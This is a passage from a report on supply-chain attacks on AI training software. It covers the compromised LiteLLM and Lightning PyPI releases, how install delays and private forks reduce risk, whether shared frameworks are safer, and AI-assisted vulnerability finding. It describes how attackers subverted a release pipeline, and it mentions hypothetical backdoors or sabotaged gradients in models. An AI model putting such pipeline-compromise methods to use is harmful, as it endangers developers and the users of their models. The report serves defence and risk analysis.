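Approval normally required a special account that worked only on one physical device in the company's office. Earlier the same week, LiteLLM had relaxed that rule to publish fixes faster and let any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token, though doing so would have left more traces.

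LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). If the file had a PyPI attestation, as trusted publishing would normally produce, the attestation was valid and identified the right workflow. It would not have identified the lookalike repository, because the workflow fetched the code from there after it had started. In November, LiteLLM stopped storing a key for signing its images, which is sensible but wouldn't have stopped an attacker who controlled the pipeline.

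Comparing the package with its source did expose the attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, checked every file in the source archive against the public repository. The archive didn't match its own tag, but it did match a later commit, apart from five edited files and a missing folder. Four of the edits were harmless and also appeared in earlier releases. The fifth added a line that copied the malware's folder into the wheel. An automatic comparison would therefore have flagged LiteLLM's genuine releases too, and people tend to ignore checks that raise false alarms.

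### Stolen keys and altered training

The attackers hit add-on libraries and, in 2022, a dependency of PyTorch's nightly builds. They did not replace any release of PyTorch or JAX, and many large training runs may use none of these packages. But an add-on installed in the same environment can read and alter whatever PyTorch can, so checking PyTorch carefully protects very little if a developer lets its engineers install other packages freely.

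All five attacks targeted credentials, and there is no evidence that any of them changed a model. But an attacker who stole a key to the storage that holds training data or checkpoints could alter them later without touching any software. The October version of LiteLLM also installed a program that contacted the attacker every hour for new code to run, so the attacker could have used it for almost anything. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, quotes Microsoft as saying it saw the Lightning malware on only a small number of devices.

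Some defences against theft don't work against sabotage. Cutting a cluster off from the internet, including DNS, keeps stolen passwords from getting out, but it doesn't stop a sabotaged kernel from computing slightly wrong gradients. The 2026 attacks came to light within hours, but a wrong rounding rule could go unnoticed for much longer because it needs no hidden files or odd network traffic.

### What a week's delay prevents

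Lightning's malicious versions were reportedly available for 42 minutes. Suppose a company's CI servers installed the newest version 24 times that day, at random times. Each installation had a 42 in 1,440 chance of falling within the window, so the chance of at least one infection was

1 − (1 − 42/1,440)²⁴ ≈ 51%

If the servers had instead run exactly once an hour, the risk would have been 70%, because a 42-minute window covers 70% of an hour. A company that built one container image that day and copied it to 10,000 machines installed the package only once, so its risk was about 3%, but an infection would have reached every machine.

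The same calculation for the other attacks of 2026 uses PyPI's figure for March, the times in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) for October, and Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* for November:

| Package | Time available | Risk with 24 random installations | Risk with a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min | 93% | None |
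| Lightning, April | 42 min | 51% | None |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 h 44 min | 83% | None |
| agent-framework, November | 45 min | 53% | None |

The last column is zero because PyPI had removed every malicious version well before it was a week old. Since April 2026, pip has had a setting that ignores files newer than a chosen number of days, and the installer uv has one too. A lock file gives the same protection until somebody updates it, so it works best alongside this setting. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installations in March fetched the newest version automatically.

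Seven days is a reasonable delay. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 92% of malware reports within a day and all of them within four days. Those times start from the report, though, and the infected xz release was public for over a month before anyone reported it. A delay also relies on other people to find the malware. If everyone waited, victims would no longer report it in the first week, but researchers who scan new uploads still could. In October, one of them reported the LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it came out.

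A strict delay also holds back security fixes, so if attackers are already using a flaw in PyTorch, a developer stays exposed for seven days after the fix is out. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a tool that watches for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the delay for security fixes by default, and an engineer can override the delay by hand for a single package.

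How urgent a fix is depends on who can reach the software. Outsiders can't directly exploit most flaws on a training cluster with no internet connection, so waiting a week adds little risk. A public server that answers users' questions may need the fix the same day, even if it runs the same version of PyTorch.

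## Does a shared framework make training safer?

Almost every large developer trains with PyTorch or JAX, so a flaw in either one, or a fix for it, reaches several companies at once. Security experts were arguing about which effect matters more long before PyTorch existed. Some compare shared software to a monoculture, a field planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Others think widely used code becomes safer because many people examine and repair it.

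### The monoculture argument

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the case against Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Complex software always contains flaws, and attackers will find some of them.
2. Computers that run the same software share its flaws.
3. Someone who has learned to break into one of these computers can break into the rest without further study.
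4. If the attack can reach them all, having more identical computers doesn't help. Only a mixture of different software limits the damage.

Their examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms that had spread rapidly from one Windows machine to the next.

A worm would have trouble reaching a training cluster that its owner has cut off from the internet, but a malicious framework release can get in because developers download it themselves. They download it at different times, however, so some may still be running an older version when somebody reports the problem.

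Geer and colleagues also expected ordinary users, who owned powerful computers and knew little about security, to suffer the worst damage. They thought society could protect a few valuable targets by assigning enough skilled people to them. A frontier developer's cluster is that kind of target, so their argument applies better to the many universities and small companies that install the standard wheel.

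A recent flaw in PyTorch put people who download other people's models at greater risk than frontier developers. PyTorch has a restricted mode for loading checkpoints, called "weights_only", that is meant to be safe for untrusted files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, before version 2.10.0 a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory even in this mode, and possibly run the attacker's code. A frontier developer mostly loads checkpoints it has made itself, so an attacker would first have needed access to its storage.

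Diversity also costs money. Replying to the monoculture argument on a security mailing list, Florian Weimer (2003) said he would rather see companies spend enough on defending a uniform system, since many had taken no precautions against the recent worms. His point is stronger for training software, because few people can review GPU code and five separate stacks would have to divide those reviewers among them.

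Some diversity is possible within a single product. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported Microsoft's March 2006 announcement that Windows Vista would include "code-scrambling diversity". Each computer runs the same program but places it at different memory addresses, so an attack that relies on fixed addresses usually fails. This makes flaws like the one in PyTorch's loader harder to exploit, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the source code or a wrong rounding rule, which have the same effect at any address.

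### The many-eyes argument

Eric Raymond set out the opposing view in his essay *Release Early, Release Often*, using Linux as his example. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote. He argued that more users run a program in more ways, so they come across more of its bugs. Because the source is open, they can also look for the cause, and a fix will be obvious to somebody. Frequent releases then get the fix to everyone.

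*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, provides some support for the idea that a shared framework is safer. It followed the operating system OpenBSD over 22 years and the browser Firefox over nine, and found that both became less vulnerable. Much of the improvement probably came from repairs, since newer developers weren't necessarily writing safer code. But Firefox, which has far more users, had a much higher density of vulnerabilities than OpenBSD. Popularity evidently matters less than how carefully people write and check the code.

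Vulnerabilities can also go unfixed for years. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) found that vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted about four years on average before developers discovered and fixed them. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time. The average was about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

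Having more people work on a file isn't a good sign either. Meneely and Williams (2009) found that files in a version of the Linux kernel that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) found that Chromium files reviewed by more people were also more likely to be vulnerable, even allowing for file size. Extra reviewers probably don't cause vulnerabilities. Difficult code gets more reviewers and contains more mistakes, and people look harder for flaws in code that attackers care about.

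The same Chromium study found fewer vulnerabilities in files whose reviewers had worked on security fixes. Someone assessing PyTorch's distributed-training module should therefore ask how many of its nine active maintainers have handled such fixes.

Raymond's argument works best for faults that users notice. Even millions of users may never notice a slightly wrong gradient, and may never set off a backdoor with a secret trigger, so finding these faults depends on the few people who read the code or deliberately test it.

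### Five developers, one stack or five

A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose five developers share one stack, and attackers have a 1% chance of compromising it in a given year. Now suppose instead that each developer has its own stack, with a 2% chance of compromise because fewer people check it, and that attacks on separate stacks are independent.

| | One shared stack at 1% | Five separate stacks at 2% each |
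|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims a year | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one victim | 1% | 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% |
| Chance that all five are victims | 1% | 0.02⁵, or about 1 in 300 million |

Sharing a framework halves the average number of developers affected, but when the shared framework fails, all five are affected. Whether sharing is better depends on how much worse it is to lose all five developers' models at once than one at a time.

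If one compromised developer does 1 unit of harm to society, separate stacks do an average of 0.1 units a year. The shared stack does an average of 0.01 times the harm of a joint failure each year, so the two are equal when a joint failure does 10 units of harm. Sharing is therefore better unless compromising all five developers together does more than twice as much harm as five separate compromises. It might, because if every leading model had the same backdoor, customers would have no clean model to switch to, and investigators would have no unaffected one for comparison.

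But if a single backdoored model could cause a catastrophe, the relevant risk is that at least one developer is compromised, and that is nearly ten times less likely with a shared stack. Anyone who cites the worst possible outcome as a reason for diversity should therefore say whether it requires one compromised developer or all of them.

The 1% and 2% are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures. Attackers would gain more from compromising the shared stack, so they might try harder. If that raised its risk to 2%, sharing would no longer reduce the average, and the joint failure would be twice as likely as at 1%.

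### How different are PyTorch and JAX?

Real developers are somewhere between these two cases. They mainly use two frameworks, which have much of the software beneath them in common:

| Layer | PyTorch on Nvidia GPUs | JAX on Nvidia GPUs | JAX on TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main compiler | TorchInductor and Triton | XLA, with some use of Triton | XLA |
| Compiler toolkit | LLVM | LLVM | LLVM |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | NCCL | Google's libtpu |
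| Driver | Nvidia's | Nvidia's | Google's |
| Language and operating system | Python and Linux | Python and Linux | Python and Linux |

A developer that switches from PyTorch to JAX but keeps its Nvidia GPUs still depends on Nvidia's assembler, driver and communication library. Changing chips therefore adds more diversity than changing frameworks. Even a developer that changes both will normally keep Linux and Python, and often the same package index and code-hosting service.

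Anthropic's (2026) list of AI-discovered vulnerabilities includes two in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights, and one in the container software runc that let a malicious container image write to the host machine's files. An attacker who had already gotten some code onto a machine could have used flaws like these against PyTorch and JAX users alike.

In the five-developer example, suppose that each separate stack still has a 2% risk, but that 0.5 percentage points of it come from software all five use. The average remains 0.1 victims a year, but the chance of losing all five rises from almost zero to 0.5%. Separate stacks would then lead to twice as many victims on average as a fully shared stack, while only halving the chance of losing all five.

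Separate projects can also share flaws because engineers copy code between them. In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted data from the network without checking who had sent it, then decoded it with pickle, a Python format whose decoder can run any code hidden in the data. Meta fixed the flaw that October. Oligo later found nearly the same flaw in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM.

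All of these programs run finished models, but developers also use vLLM to generate answers during reinforcement learning. The fixes spread more slowly than the code. vLLM and Nvidia fixed their code in May 2025, seven months after Meta, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published its findings that November, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Anyone who counted these programs as independent would have greatly overestimated their diversity.

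### The security value of a private fork

A private fork gives a developer some protection from flaws in the shared code without requiring a completely separate stack. If the developer copies upstream changes a few weeks late, other users may discover a harmful change before the developer adopts it. An exploit written for the public version may also fail against the altered code.

Suppose all five developers keep forks of the shared stack, and each has an even chance of avoiding a harmful upstream change until somebody discovers it. The chance that all five are victims falls from 1% to 1% × 0.5⁵, or about 0.03%, and the average falls to 0.025 victims a year. If each fork's own code adds a 0.5% risk, the average returns to 0.05, the same as with the shared stack. All five would almost never be victims at once, but the chance of at least one victim would rise from 1% to about 3.4%.

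These figures hold only if each developer's luck is independent of the others'. But a change that stays hidden for two years would probably get into every fork, however cautious the owners are.

Forks also receive fixes late. A Red Hat (2026) ticket for the checkpoint-loading flaw in Fedora Linux's copy of PyTorch, opened on 28 January 2026, still had the status "NEW" when it was last edited in May. The ticket doesn't prove that Fedora's users were vulnerable, because Red Hat leaves that check to the package's maintainer, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the check had happened.

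Even upstream projects can forget to add a fix to older versions they still support. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses research into security fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version. Such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. An attacker who reads the public fix learns what is wrong with every copy that lacks it, including private forks.

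Ideally, the owner of a fork would take security fixes immediately and delay everything else. But those fixes are hard to recognise when a project lists a data-corrupting fault among its ordinary bugs, as Nvidia did with NCCL. A private fork also has fewer people reading its code, and outsiders can't report mistakes they can't see, so a fork may have no known vulnerabilities because nobody has examined it.

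### AI-assisted bug finding

Raymond quoted Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as saying that finding a bug was harder than understanding it. AI models have changed that by making bugs easier to find. One company's AI system found all twelve new vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced on 27 January 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking, reporting and patching as the new limits on progress.

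Anthropic's figures for the flaws its models have found in open-source projects show the backlog. The May numbers come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

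The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 monoculture report with Geer, said in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data seemed "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic does publish the details of a flaw once its disclosure period ends. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent many others to maintainers without outside review.

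Maintainers have to spend time even on correct reports. In his October presentation, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), the maintainer of curl, says each one takes hours or days to assess and few contain fixes. He also gets duplicates because several people run the same tools.

Reports seem to help more when somebody checks them first and proposes a fix. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of them, though only 14 fixes had appeared in a release (商傳媒, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*, 2026). None of the six projects was a training framework. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that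 Anthropic now offers maintainers a free scanner that also proposes fixes.

The clearest results for PyTorch itself come from Phoenix, a tool that uses a language model to check whether assumptions in PyTorch's Python code still hold in the C++ and GPU code beneath it. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phoenix found 31 new bugs and raised only five false alarms. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the bugs and merged 20 of the researchers' patches. Two AI-based tools that test PyTorch by running generated programs found only one of the 31, but they found 19 bugs that Phoenix missed.

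Ordinary users might never report two of the bugs. One could make PyTorch read gradients from the wrong part of a batch without crashing. The other, a missing pair of parentheses in code that coordinates GPUs, made the program multiply the size of a buffer by the number of GPUs instead of dividing by it. With eight GPUs, a safety check would have accepted up to 64 times as many communication channels as it should have, so a program could have used memory outside its share of the buffer.

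The merged patches show that PyTorch can benefit quickly when outsiders do most of the work, but the project is sometimes slow to respond. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes another flaw in how PyTorch loads saved models, for which a working exploit was public. Someone had reported the flaw early through a pull request, but according to OSV the project had not responded.

Much of the other published work is about software that both frameworks use. *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (Kim, 2026) describes how Microsoft extended its AI-assisted search from Windows to the Linux kernel. None of the vulnerability records (CVEs) that Anthropic had published by 2 November involve a training framework, but Anthropic keeps most of its findings private until maintainers have had time to respond.

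Attackers can use the same methods. Phoenix ran on GPT-5.4, a commercial model, and needed only the public source code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Maintainers therefore have less time to prepare a release while keeping a flaw secret, and a private fork that is slow to adopt fixes becomes even riskier.

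AI also weakens the old argument that private code has too few readers. A frontier developer can have its models check its fork every night, and those models may be stronger than any that outsiders can use. A university with a modified copy of PyTorch has less money for such checks and would gain more from staying close to the public version.

But searching for bugs with language models can create a monoculture too. If most projects and companies use the same few models, they will find many of the same bugs, as Stenberg's duplicates suggest, and probably miss many of the same ones. In the PyTorch study, Phoenix and the two testing tools all used the same language model but found largely different bugs, so varying the method can help even when the model stays the same.
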